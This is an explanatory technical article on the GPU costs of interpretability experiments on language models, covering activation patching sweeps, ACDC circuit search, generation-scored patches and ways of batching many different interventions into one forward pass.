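# Why interpretability experiments are hard to batch and parallelise on GPUs, and how researchers speed them up

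## How a GPU runs a language model and what an intervention changes

Interpretability research tries to explain how a neural network gets from its input to its output. With language models, this work is largely experimental. A researcher runs a model on some text, records numbers inside it, changes a few of them, and checks what happens to the output. These experiments run on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that apply the same arithmetic to large blocks of numbers at once. Engineers have made language models very fast on GPUs, mostly for companies that serve chatbots. In doing so, they assumed that the model performs the same computation for every input and that nobody needs any number except the final output. Interpretability experiments break at least one of these assumptions, and often both.

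### From text to prediction

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper presenting a browser tool for experiments on model internals. A model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use in experiments.

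The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds to the vector at each token position, and the running total is called the residual stream. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads carry information between positions, and a head at one position takes a weighted mix of information only from that position and earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and holds most of the layer's weights, the numbers set by training. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model assigns a higher probability of coming next to tokens with higher logits.

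One run from input to logits is a forward pass. Any value that the model computes along the way is an activation.

### A hook and a patch

Most researchers run their models in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and access the activations through hooks, which are functions they attach to chosen points in the model. Each time the forward pass reaches one of these points, PyTorch calls the function with the current activation. The function can save a copy or return different numbers, which the remaining layers then use. Changing activations in this way is called an intervention.

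The best-known intervention is activation patching. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* works through the usual teaching example, in which GPT-2 Small is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and predicts "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification because the model has to work out who receives the bag. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. The original sentence is the clean prompt, and the altered one is the corrupted prompt. Nanda subtracts the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary" to measure which name the model scores higher.

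The experiment starts with a forward pass on the clean prompt, while hooks save the residual stream at every layer and position. A second pass, on the corrupted prompt, gives the baseline score. A third pass runs the corrupted prompt again, but a hook swaps in the saved clean vector at one chosen layer and position. Layers before the swap compute the same values as in the second pass, while later layers use the altered stream. If the score moves back towards "Mary", that single vector held enough information to restore the clean answer.

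Nanda found that in the early layers, only a patch at the second name has much effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. Patches before the second name cannot have any effect because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at those positions are identical in both runs.

The patch itself adds very little computation. The hook copies 768 numbers, while the forward pass around it performs roughly a quarter of a billion arithmetic operations per token. Each patched pass produces only one score, so for the full picture Nanda repeats the third pass for every layer and every position in a patching sweep. One pair of prompts is also a noisy sample. GPT-2 Small has a fixed bias of about 1 logit towards "John", which is large compared with the total difference of about 3. Nanda therefore swaps the roles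 of the two prompts and averages over eight prompts, but would have preferred many more.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found that activation patching (also called causal tracing or interchange intervention) can lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter, depending on the metric and on how the prompt is corrupted. A researcher can compute a second metric from the logits they already have, but each new kind of corruption needs another sweep, which multiplies the number of runs again.

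### Why a GPU needs many tokens at once

How fast a GPU does arithmetic and how fast it reads numbers from its own memory both matter here. For the H100 SXM, a data-centre GPU, NVIDIA lists a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and an arithmetic speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second in bf16, the two-byte number format in which most models run. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains that the chip reaches this arithmetic speed only on matrices with a regular pattern of zeros. The maximum for ordinary matrices is half that, about 990 trillion operations per second.

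For each token, the GPU multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. Each weight occupies two bytes, so the GPU does one operation per token for every byte of weights it reads, or B operations per byte when it processes B tokens together. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which is about 295 operations per byte. With fewer than about 300 tokens in the pass, the arithmetic units are therefore idle while they wait for weights, and an extra token adds almost no time. Above about 300 tokens, arithmetic limits the speed and each extra token makes the pass longer.

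The figure is a guide and no more. The GPU must also read the inputs of each matrix multiplication and write its outputs. For a matrix of D by F weights, How To Scale Your Model gives the full ratio of operations to bytes as

BDF / (BD + DF + BF)

which comes to roughly B only when B is much smaller than D and F. Small models do not meet that condition. GPT-2 Small's MLP matrices measure 768 by 3,072, and putting those numbers into the formula moves the threshold from 300 to about 570 tokens. In the other direction, real H100s reach only 80 to 85% of their nominal arithmetic speed, which lowers it somewhat.

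Batches help because the threshold applies to the total number of tokens, whichever prompts they belong to. A batch is a set of inputs that the GPU processes together in one forward pass, with each input forming one row. The John and Mary prompt is about 15 tokens long, so a single patched run uses about 5% of the arithmetic the H100 could do in the time it takes to read the weights from memory. Twenty rows of that length would reach the 300-token threshold. A researcher running a sweep could put twenty patches into one batch, but each row would need a different change, at a different layer or position, and the model code has no natural place to make changes row by row.

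### Prefill and decode

A forward pass produces one new token. To write a paragraph, the software repeatedly appends the new token to the input and runs the model again. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so adding a token doesn't change the activations of those before it, and most of the work in each new run would repeat the previous one. Later tokens use only two vectors from an earlier token in each attention head, its key and its value. The software keeps these in memory as the KV cache, so each new run has to process only the newest token.

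Generation thus has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache, so a single prompt of a few hundred tokens is enough to cross the 300-token threshold. In decode the model generates one token per sequence in each pass, so it must process about 300 sequences at once to reach the threshold. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) measured both phases on Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. In prefill from an empty cache, the large matrix multiplications ran at 92% of the peak arithmetic rate of the processors they occupied, compared with 9% in decode.

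How long should a decode step take? How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives a lower limit for small batches:

step time = (weights + batch size × KV cache per sequence) / memory bandwidth

Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters and 16 GB of weights, which an H100 reads in 4.8 milliseconds. Its KV cache takes about 130 kilobytes per token. For one sequence of 100 tokens, the cache adds almost nothing to the reading time. For a hundred such sequences, it adds 1.3 GB and the step takes 5.2 milliseconds, so the GPU generates a hundred tokens in little more time than it needs for one. Batching helps less with long texts, because each sequence has its own cache that the GPU must read separately. A hundred sequences of 2,048 tokens have 27 GB of cache, more than the weights, which raises the minimum step time to nearly 13 milliseconds.

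A patch at layer 10 changes the residual stream from there on, which changes the keys and values that layer 10 and the layers above it compute at that position and at later ones. A researcher can reuse any cached keys and values from an unpatched run that the patch could not have affected, but the rest are wrong for the patched run. If a long generation has an intervention at every token, the hook has to run at every decode step.

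### Kernels and launches

Memory bandwidth means that Llama-3-8B needs at least about five milliseconds to generate each token for a single sequence. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* reports a time close to this limit, 5.27 milliseconds per token with 2,048 tokens of context. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) ran the nearly identical Llama-3.1-8B in plain PyTorch on an H100, with the same batch size and context length. It reached only 30% of the speed that memory bandwidth would permit, or about 16 milliseconds per token.

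Part of the difference arises on the way from Python to the GPU. A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs, called kernels, which do things like multiply two matrices, normalise a vector or add two vectors. The CPU has to launch each one. In eager execution, PyTorch's ordinary mode, Python reaches a line of model code, PyTorch picks a suitable kernel for it, and the CPU passes the kernel to the GPU. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) measured the time spent on these steps on two Hopper GPUs. Launching a kernel that does nothing takes about 4.7 microseconds on an H100. The Python code and PyTorch's own bookkeeping add to that, bringing the total in GPT-2 to nearly 14 microseconds per kernel.

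The CPU can queue kernels ahead of the GPU, so launch time doesn't matter if each kernel runs for longer than the next launch takes. In small models the kernels are too short for this. Vellaisamy and colleagues ran the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the same model as in the John and Mary example, on an H200 with a 512-token input. One forward pass launched about 380 kernels, which took the CPU 5.0 milliseconds to launch and the GPU 1.7 milliseconds to execute. With 16 rows in the batch, launch time rose only to 5.5 milliseconds, while execution time rose to 15.4. The two times were equal somewhere between 4 and 8 rows.

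Those rows were 512 tokens long. At 15 tokens a row, well over a hundred John and Mary prompts should fit into a pass before the GPU has as much work to do as the CPU. In small models, then, kernel launches often still limit the speed of patching at 300 tokens, so a batch can grow past that threshold without taking noticeably longer.

The number of launches depends on the model's code and hardly changes with the number of tokens. Llama-3.2-1B needed 850 launches to prefill 512 tokens and about 844 for each decode step, which processes one token. Launch overhead therefore slows decode more than prefill. When Vellaisamy and colleagues raised the batch from 1 to 16 sequences on an H100, decode took only 1.3 times as long and produced almost 12 times as many tokens per second. Extra CPU cores do not help, because one thread issues all the launches.

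Model size is a poor predictor of how much kernel launches slow a model down. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) compares two "looped" models, which send each token through the same layers several times. Under eager PyTorch, Ouro-2.6B reached 18% of the speed that memory bandwidth would allow, while the somewhat larger Huginn-3.5B reached 74%. Ouro's GPU sat idle 65% of the time, mainly because of launches. The slowdown is worst in mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many alternative MLPs. Vellaisamy and colleagues measured OLMoE-1B/7B at 2,048 tokens of context and a batch of 4, and found that it launched about 9,300 kernels per decode step, eleven times as many as Llama-3.2-1B. Even at a batch of 16, the CPU still limited its speed.

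Kernel launches take up a larger share of the run time on a faster GPU, because the kernels finish sooner but launching them takes just as long. Chen tested this with Qwen-2.5-7B by having the GPU replay a recorded sequence of kernels (a CUDA graph) instead of having the CPU launch them one by one. The step became 3% faster on the L4, a cheaper GPU with less than a tenth of the H100's memory bandwidth. On the H100, it fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds.

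Chen concludes that launch overhead explains the H100's shortfall, which seems to me more than the experiment supports.

Reading the weights and the cache would take about 4.6 milliseconds. The eager step took about 10 milliseconds longer than that minimum, and the replay removed 3 of those. *We Bought the Whole GPU* (2025), from the Stanford group Hazy Research, describes another loss inside the GPU, where no weights move while a kernel starts up or winds down. It reports that even vLLM and SGLang, two programs built for fast inference, used only about half of an H100's bandwidth when running Llama-3.2-1B on a single sequence. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025), from the same group, reports 78% after merging the whole forward pass into one kernel. Hooks run between kernels, so they cannot intervene partway through a merged forward pass.

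### Three costs

An interpretability experiment can be slow because it needs too many runs, because each run is slow, or because it produces too much data. A rough formula keeps these apart. Suppose that an experiment needs N runs and packs B of them into each forward pass, that a pass takes t seconds, and that the experiment saves D bytes, which leave the GPU at W bytes per second. If the copying does not overlap with the computing, then

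total time ≈ (N / B) × t + D / W

A patching sweep is slow mainly because N is large. The sweep needs a run for every combination of component, layer, position and prompt pair that the researcher wants to test. Each run is small, since the prompts are short, the model generates no text, and only a score is kept. Halving t halves the total time, but a larger B, or a method that estimates many patches from a few runs, can cut it by orders of magnitude.

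Steering is slow mostly because of t. The researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes, to push the text towards some topic or tone, and judges the result by reading it. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 decode steps, one after another, with a hook in each. This takes 2.5 seconds at 5 milliseconds a step, or 8 seconds at 16 milliseconds a step. Batching lets the researcher collect many answers at once but does not make any single answer finish sooner.

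Probes are small classifiers that detect some property from a model's activations. Running a probe while the model generates text slows down every decode step, much as steering does. Training one usually takes few resources because the dataset is small. If the model's residual stream has 4,096 numbers, storing one vector for each of 10,000 examples takes about 80 megabytes.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of a large dictionary, takes far more activations. For a first SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, the interpretability company Goodfire collected activations from a single layer over 3 billion tokens. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* reports that they took up about 33 terabytes after compression, roughly 400 times the memory of an H100. When the text already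 exists, every pass is a prefill, the phase that GPUs handle best. Speeding up those passes further helps only if the activations can be copied and written to disk as fast as the GPUs produce them.

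## Counting the runs an experiment needs and finding which are independent

Before writing any code, a researcher can work out how many runs a patching sweep needs by multiplying the number of places to patch by the number of prompt pairs and the number of ways to corrupt the prompt. Each pair also needs two unpatched runs, one to save activations and one to get the baseline score, but these add little to the total. The number of places varies most, because a "place" can be a component, a connection between two components, or a whole route through the model.

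### Nodes, edges and paths

*How To Do Patching Fast*, a post presenting the patching library AutoCircuit, treats the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs. Each node adds its output to the residual stream, where it becomes part of the input to every later node, so an edge connects each node to every later one.

Node patching, which is ordinary activation patching, replaces one component's output for everything downstream, as in the John and Mary example. A model with L layers and H heads per layer has L × (H + 1) heads and MLPs, and the number of runs grows linearly with this total.

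Edge patching changes what one component receives from another. Suppose head A writes to the residual stream in layer 3 and head B reads from it in layer 9. B's input is the sum of everything earlier components wrote. A hook subtracts A's current output from this sum, adds A's output from the other prompt, and passes the result only to B, so all other components still receive A's original output. Patching every edge that leaves A has the same effect as patching A as a node.

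The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. In GPT-2 Small, a head in layer l (counting from 0) can read the embedded tokens and the outputs of twelve heads and one MLP from each layer below, or 1 + 13l outputs in total. Each output counts as three edges because the head reads it separately to compute its queries, keys and values. Across all layers, that makes 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 lead into MLPs and 157 into the logits, for a total of 32,491. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) gives the same total for GPT-2 Small and 2,235,025 for GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family.

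Path patching changes the information that travels along one route from input to output. At each layer, a route in GPT-2 Small can pass through one of twelve heads or skip them all, then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 choices per layer and, across 12 layers, 26^12 routes, or about 10^17.

| What one patch changes | Growth | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a head or MLP | linear in components | 156 | 1,248 |
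| One edge | roughly quadratic in components | 32,491 | 2,235,025 |
| One path | exponential in layers | about 10^17 | about 10^82 |

Even a single experiment on paths can require a lot of computation. Suppose one route runs from head A through an MLP to head C, and another runs from head B through the same MLP to head D. To patch only these two routes, the software has to compute the MLP on two different inputs and send each result to a different head. In general, every component may need its own copy of everything upstream, and according to *How To Do Patching Fast*, the amount of computation is exponential in the number of layers. If each component needs only one version of its input, edge patching can run the experiment in an ordinary forward pass. Sometimes this means starting from the corrupted prompt and patching clean values into the rest of the model.

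The names can mislead anyone estimating how many runs a published method needs. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023), which mapped how GPT-2 Small does indirect object identification, uses "path patching" for the narrower operation of changing what one head sends to another, directly or through MLPs. The number of tests is therefore closer to the edge count than to 10^17.

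### A count for GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, 25 in each of its 48 layers. Patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs for one prompt pair. Averaging over eight pairs, as Nanda did, raises this to 960,000 runs.

Doing 120,000 runs one at a time on GPT-2 XL would take about 40 minutes, or 20 milliseconds per run. This estimate scales up the 5 milliseconds of kernel launches per pass that Vellaisamy and colleagues measured for GPT-2 Small, assuming that launch time grows in proportion to the number of layers, of which GPT-2 XL has four times as many. The arithmetic alone would take an H100 about 45 seconds at 80% of its nominal speed, since the sweep processes 12 million tokens at about 3 billion operations each. No real sweep will reach that speed, but packing the runs into large batches could make the sweep up to fifty times faster.

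If the two prompts first differ at token 61, patching any of the first 60 positions has no effect, so those runs can be skipped, which leaves 48,000. Each remaining run can start at the patched layer from a saved copy of the residual stream, because the earlier layers would produce the same activations as before. Averaged over all layers, this saves about half the computation.

Starting with a coarser sweep saves more runs. The researcher first patches each head at all positions at once, which takes 1,200 runs, and then tests each position separately for only the twenty heads with the largest effects, which takes another 2,000. This can miss a head whose effects at different positions cancel out.

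Testing every pair of heads takes 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 runs, again with each head patched at all positions at once. On the same assumptions, these runs would take four hours one at a time, while the arithmetic alone would take four and a half minutes. Patching each position separately would raise the number of pairs to 7.2 billion.

### Runs that have to wait for other runs

In a fixed sweep, the researcher can list all the patches in advance and no result changes the list, so the runs are independent. A GPU can process them in any order and many at a time, or several GPUs can divide them up. The two-stage sweep adds one wait, since the second list depends on the results of the first, but the runs within each stage are still independent.

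A search is much harder to speed up when each result determines the next run. The standard example is ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. It searches for a circuit, a small set of edges that can do a task without the rest of the model.

ACDC starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces the value on the edge with the value from a corrupted prompt. Edges that it removed earlier keep their corrupted values. It then compares the model's output probabilities with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. If G is the full model, H the current circuit and e the edge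 under test, ACDC removes e when

KL(G, H without e) − KL(G, H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. Otherwise it restores the edge. Then it moves on to the next one, with H updated.

Conmy and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because it works for any next-token prediction, while a logit difference requires the researcher to name the tokens to compare. One of their tests used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. In this test, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, all of which researchers had previously found by hand.

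The order of the tests matters because components can duplicate each other. Suppose that two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. Each looks dispensable when tested separately in the intact model, but removing both would break the model. ACDC removes the first edge, then tests the second with the first already gone. The output changes, so ACDC keeps the second edge. If it had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first. The second test depends on the outcome of the first, so the two cannot simply run in parallel.

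Wu and Barez report that ACDC took about 18,000 seconds, or five hours, on an A100 to find the circuit for a single prompt in GPT-2 Large. They attribute this to the two forward passes that ACDC needs for each edge. Gradient methods, which estimate the effects of all edges together, took less than 10 seconds. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers of 20 heads and, counted in the same way as above, about 811,000 edges. If ACDC tested every edge, it ran about 1.6 million passes one after another at an average of 11 milliseconds each, so the run was long because of the number of passes, not because each one was slow.

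The second pass per edge looks avoidable. One pass computes the score with the edge patched and the other computes it with the edge unpatched, but ACDC already has the unpatched score from earlier steps. This baseline changes only when ACDC removes an edge, and the new baseline is then the score from that edge's patched pass.

The tests in the queue could also be batched, because ACDC removes nearly every edge it tests. The software could guess that the next 32 edges will all be removed, then run a batch in which the first row removes one edge, the second removes two, and so on up to 32. The differences between neighbouring rows are exactly the quantities that ACDC compares with τ. If an edge fails the test, the software keeps it, discards the rows after it and starts a new batch from there. With 68 edges to keep out of 32,491, this would take fewer than 1,100 batched passes and, apart from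 rounding errors, give the same circuit. However, each row needs a different set of patches, which ordinary model code does not support.

A simpler way to use more hardware is to run several searches at once. Searches on different prompts or with different thresholds don't depend on each other, so each can run on its own GPU. This produces more circuits per day, though each search still takes five hours.

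*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares ACDC's slower, sequential search with EAP-IG, a gradient method that scores each edge separately and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In models larger than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79 to 99% of the original accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered only 2 to 15%. The paper's explanation is that the top-scoring edges may not connect into a working circuit. But EAP-IG also estimates the scores instead of measuring them, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from scoring each edge without accounting for earlier decisions about other edges.

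### Patches judged by a written answer

The counts so far assume that one forward pass is enough to score a patch, which is true when the researcher only needs the logits for the next token. But some behaviours, such as avoiding commas or reaching 300 words, can only be scored once the model has finished writing its answer.

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) studied Qwen3, a family of models that can write out their reasoning before they answer. A switch turns this "thinking" on or off without changing the weights. Changing the switch flipped the result, from pass to fail or the reverse, for 10 to 20% of prompts on a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. A patching experiment tested whether the difference was already present while the model processed the prompt, a stage called prefill. For each instruction whose result had flipped, Senthil Kumar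 saved activations from the passing run and copied them into the prefill of the failing run, one component in one layer at a time. After each copy, the model wrote a new answer of up to 4,096 tokens, and the program checked it.

The sweep covered every layer of four models, which have 28, 36, 36 and 40 layers. It patched the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer, so each instruction took between 84 and 120 patches, depending on the model. There were 215 flipped instructions across the four models, which required between 18,000 and 26,000 patches in total.

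These patches would take well under an hour if each needed only one forward pass, but each generates a written answer, which can take up to 4,096 passes, one after another. On a single A100-class GPU, the patching took a few hours for the smallest model and about a day for the larger ones. Senthil Kumar left out the 32-billion-parameter model for lack of resources.

Generation is another case where runs must happen in order, because each token in an answer depends on the tokens before it. Different answers are independent, but the hooks in this experiment handled one prompt at a time, which leaves a GPU mostly idle during decode. The hooks changed only the prefill, and the model then decoded normally from an altered KV cache, so many patched answers could in principle have shared a batch.

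A smaller sweep might have been enough here. For instructions about exact form, such as avoiding commas, 52% of the flipped results could be restored by at least one attention or MLP patch, compared with 31% for instructions that require planning, such as reaching a word count. The gap in average success rates varied little with depth, and the averages for attention and MLP patches were within 1.2 percentage points of each other. Testing one component in every fourth layer would have taken a twelfth of the compute and probably led to the same conclusion. Nobody could have known that in advance, but a pilot on a few layers would have suggested it.

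### When single patches are not enough

A sweep over single components gives each one a score. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that this score depends on what the rest of the model is computing at the time as well as on the component, so it does not measure the component's contribution alone.

There are two ways to patch a head. The researcher can run the corrupted prompt and restore the head's clean value, as in the John and Mary example, or run the clean prompt and corrupt the head. The two effects would be equal if the head's contribution simply added to everyone else's. Their difference is the interaction:

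interaction = Y(clean) − Y(clean, head corrupted) − Y(corrupted, head restored) + Y(corrupted)

Here Y is the score of a run, such as the difference between the logits of the two names. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of John and Mary sentences. The corrupted sentences used new names and repeated none of them. Restoring head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the output, raised the score by 2.58, more than any other head. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowered the score by only 0.29, the twelfth-largest effect. Restoring head 5 in layer 5, which helps to detect the repeated name, had almost no effect (0.02), but corrupting it lowered the score by 1.08, the second-largest effect. The corrupted sentence has no repeated name, so later heads can make little use of the restored head's output.

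A researcher who patches in only one direction would therefore miss one of these two heads. Patching in both directions doubles the number of patched runs, to 240,000 for the GPT-2 XL sweep. The two unpatched scores in the formula are the same for every head, and all the new runs are independent. The extra runs take little compute compared with the other demands described here.

Using more similar prompts can make the second direction unnecessary, because the interaction is small if changing the prompt barely affects either the head's output or the rest of the residual stream. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the names, the two directions ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.92. With the unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium only 0.15. But similar prompts also hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, corrupting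 heads one at a time would leave head 5 in layer 5 outside the top 26.

Patching in both directions still doesn't show how particular components affect each other. In the task with the years, corrupting the layer 1 MLP of GPT-2 Small lowered the score by 0.37, and corrupting the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.52. Corrupting both lowered it by 1.11, about 0.22 more than the sum, because each partly makes up for the loss of the other. In larger groups, corrupting more components can even do less damage. On the John and Mary sentences, corrupting the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the score by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit works, but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is corrupted.

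Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of patching a group is the sum of the single effects plus a separate term for every pair, every triple and every larger subset. Testing every pair is feasible, taking 10,296 runs for the heads of GPT-2 Small and 719,400 for GPT-2 XL, all independent. But GPT-2 XL has 287 million triples. The 26 heads of the circuit alone have 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have about 2 × 10^43, too many to search exhaustively however fast the code is.

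Measuring interactions between heads takes extra runs, but a researcher can choose which ones. Wang and colleagues first identified a group of three heads that copy the right name, knocked out the whole group, and looked for heads that became more important. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the effect of head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the three heads were knocked out. In GPT-2 XL, each test would take another 1,200 runs, so testing ten groups would take 12,000 runs instead of the 719,400 needed for all pairs. Each new sweep can fill its batches as easily as the first. Finding the groups is harder, and Wang and colleagues did that by hand.

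## Packing different interventions into one batch

A patching sweep runs the same prompt many times with a different patch each time, but model code and ordinary hooks are written for batches of different prompts that are all processed the same way.

Most interpretability libraries rely on PyTorch's hooks, as Poupart (2025), in *TDHook*, points out. PyTorch calls a hook once per forward pass and gives it the activations of all rows together, in one tensor (a block of numbers) with a dimension for the row, one for the token position and one for the entries of the vector. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, show a typical hook. It sets three neurons in an MLP of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie". One line does the work:

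`input[0][:, -1, neurons] = 10`

The colon selects every row and −1 selects the last position. With twenty prompts in the batch, the hook would change the same three neurons in all twenty.

For many experiments, it works well to batch the examples and loop over the model's components. A researcher with 1,000 pairs of John and Mary sentences can put all 1,000 corrupted sentences into one batch, patch the same head in each, and repeat this for the 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small. Each pass processes about 15,000 tokens, which keeps the GPU busy, so the Python loop over components doesn't slow the experiment down. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 such sentences in GPT-2 XL. In three of the four libraries they compared, it took 0.073 or 0.074 seconds on an H100, or about 2.3 milliseconds per sentence. By the estimate above, running a single sentence through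 GPT-2 XL takes about 20 milliseconds.

The loop becomes a problem when there are few prompts and many patches. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), a paper presenting another intervention library, reproduces a well-known experiment on GPT-2 XL. The experiment adds noise to the first four tokens of "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restores clean activations at one place and measures how far the probability of the right city recovers. With 48 layers, 7 positions and three kinds of activation, this takes 1,008 runs. The published code calls the model separately for each run, with a batch of one seven-token prompt, and supplies the clean prompt again every time.

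At 20 milliseconds a run, the loop takes at least 20 seconds. A single pass with 1,008 rows would contain 7,056 tokens, which an H100 could process in about 50 milliseconds at 40% of its peak speed. A 20-second wait is acceptable for one prompt, but the same kind of loop over every head and position of a 100-token prompt takes 40 minutes.

### One row for each patch

To pack a sweep, the researcher copies the prompt into as many rows as there are patches and keeps a list of which row gets which patch. In pseudo-code, for a sweep over heads:

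```
# row r patches head[r] in layer[r] at position pos[r]
batch = corrupted prompt, copied into R rows
rows[l] = every r with layer[r] == l        # listed before the run

hook at layer l, given z with shape [R, seq, heads, d_head]:
    r = rows[l]
    z[r, pos[r], head[r]] = clean[l, pos[r], head[r]]

score[r] = logit difference in row r, last position
```

Here `z` contains the outputs of the layer's heads, before the matrix that adds them to the residual stream, and `clean` contains the same values from the clean run. Suppose row 0 patches head 9 in layer 9 and row 1 patches head 5 in layer 5. The hook at layer 5 changes only row 1, and the hook at layer 9 changes only row 0. Attention mixes positions only within a row, so each row ends with the score it would have had in its own run, apart from small rounding differences. At each layer, a single indexed assignment patches all the rows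 that need it.

A mask does the same job. It is a tensor of zeros and ones with an entry for every row, position and head, and the hook computes

z ← mask × clean + (1 − mask) × z

This operates on every number in z, while the indexed version operates only on the patched ones. But it allows any combination of heads and positions to be patched in one row, and it keeps the tensor shapes the same whatever the patches are, which CUDA graphs require.

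The clean values can come from the same batch. In another example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the hook copies an activation from the prompt in row 0 to a different prompt in row 1 during the pass. A sweep can do the same, with the clean prompt in row 0, the unpatched corrupted prompt in row 1 and a patch in every later row. When the model reaches layer 9, row 0 already contains the clean activations for that layer, so one pass produces the baselines and the patched scores without saved activations.

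A large batch can exhaust GPU memory at the model's final step, when it computes the logits. GPT-2 XL produces a logit for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary at every position. With 2,500 rows of 100 tokens, that makes 12.6 billion logits, or 25 GB in bf16. The score depends only on the last position of each row, so the software should discard the other positions before multiplying by the final matrix, which reduces the logits to 0.25 GB.

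### Rows in nnsight and pyvene

Both libraries let rows differ, but to different degrees. In pyvene, the researcher sets the layer and component once for the whole batch. The positions go in a separate list with one entry for each intervention and each row, and the position to copy from may differ from the position to copy to. The seven positions of the Space Needle prompt therefore fit into one batch, which reduces the 1,008 calls to 144, but the researcher still has to loop over layers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that pyvene's support for complex interventions reduces its computational efficiency.

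The nnsight library accepts ordinary PyTorch indexing, so the pseudo-code above works almost unchanged. According to the library's PyPI page, a researcher can also open several "invoke" blocks within one forward pass, each with its own prompt and its own code, which can access only that block's rows. A sweep could use one block per patch, which is more convenient than indexing the rows by hand.

Blocks are convenient, but large numbers of them are slow. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the intervention code attached to a hook runs one operation after another, so a thousand blocks would add at least a thousand kernels, one for each small copy. At the 14 microseconds per kernel that Vellaisamy and colleagues measured for GPT-2, launching them would take 14 milliseconds, nearly as long as GPT-2 XL's own kernels take. The indexed version adds only a few kernels per layer.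 Index tensors are therefore better for a sweep, though blocks work well for a batch of a few dozen dissimilar interventions. The same bookkeeping problem occurs on inference servers when requests with different interventions arrive together. *vLLM-Lens*, a tool built on one such server, can apply several interpretability techniques in the same batch.

### Prompts of different lengths

Unlike copies of one prompt, different prompts often vary in length. A tensor needs rows of equal length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter prompts and masks them out of the attention computation. The rest of the model still processes the padding. If a 15-token prompt is padded to 100 tokens, 85% of the arithmetic for that prompt is wasted. Researchers can avoid most of this waste by sorting the prompts by length before dividing them into batches.

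Padding on the right cannot affect the real tokens, because each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. However, the last real token can then be in a different column in each row, so the scoring code has to look up its position. Padding on the left puts all the last tokens in one column. Generation code generally uses left padding so that every row continues from the same column.

But left padding moves the start of the prompt. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position number, so the software must restart the numbering at the first real token. Otherwise the model processes a short prompt as if it began at a later position, such as 85. Llama models use only the distance between tokens, so the shift doesn't affect them.

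Patching adds a second alignment problem, because a patch must copy from the matching token. The example with two rows shows how easily this goes wrong. It copies the activation at the end of "Colosseum" into a prompt about the Louvre, to make the model place the Louvre in Rome. Both prompts end with "is located in the city of", and the code pads on the left, so those six words must occupy the same columns in both rows, as must the last token of each building's name. Yet the code reads from column 5 and writes to column 6, which by this count contains "is". PyTorch raises no error for a valid column number, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that the prediction changes to "Rome", so the result would not have revealed the mistake.

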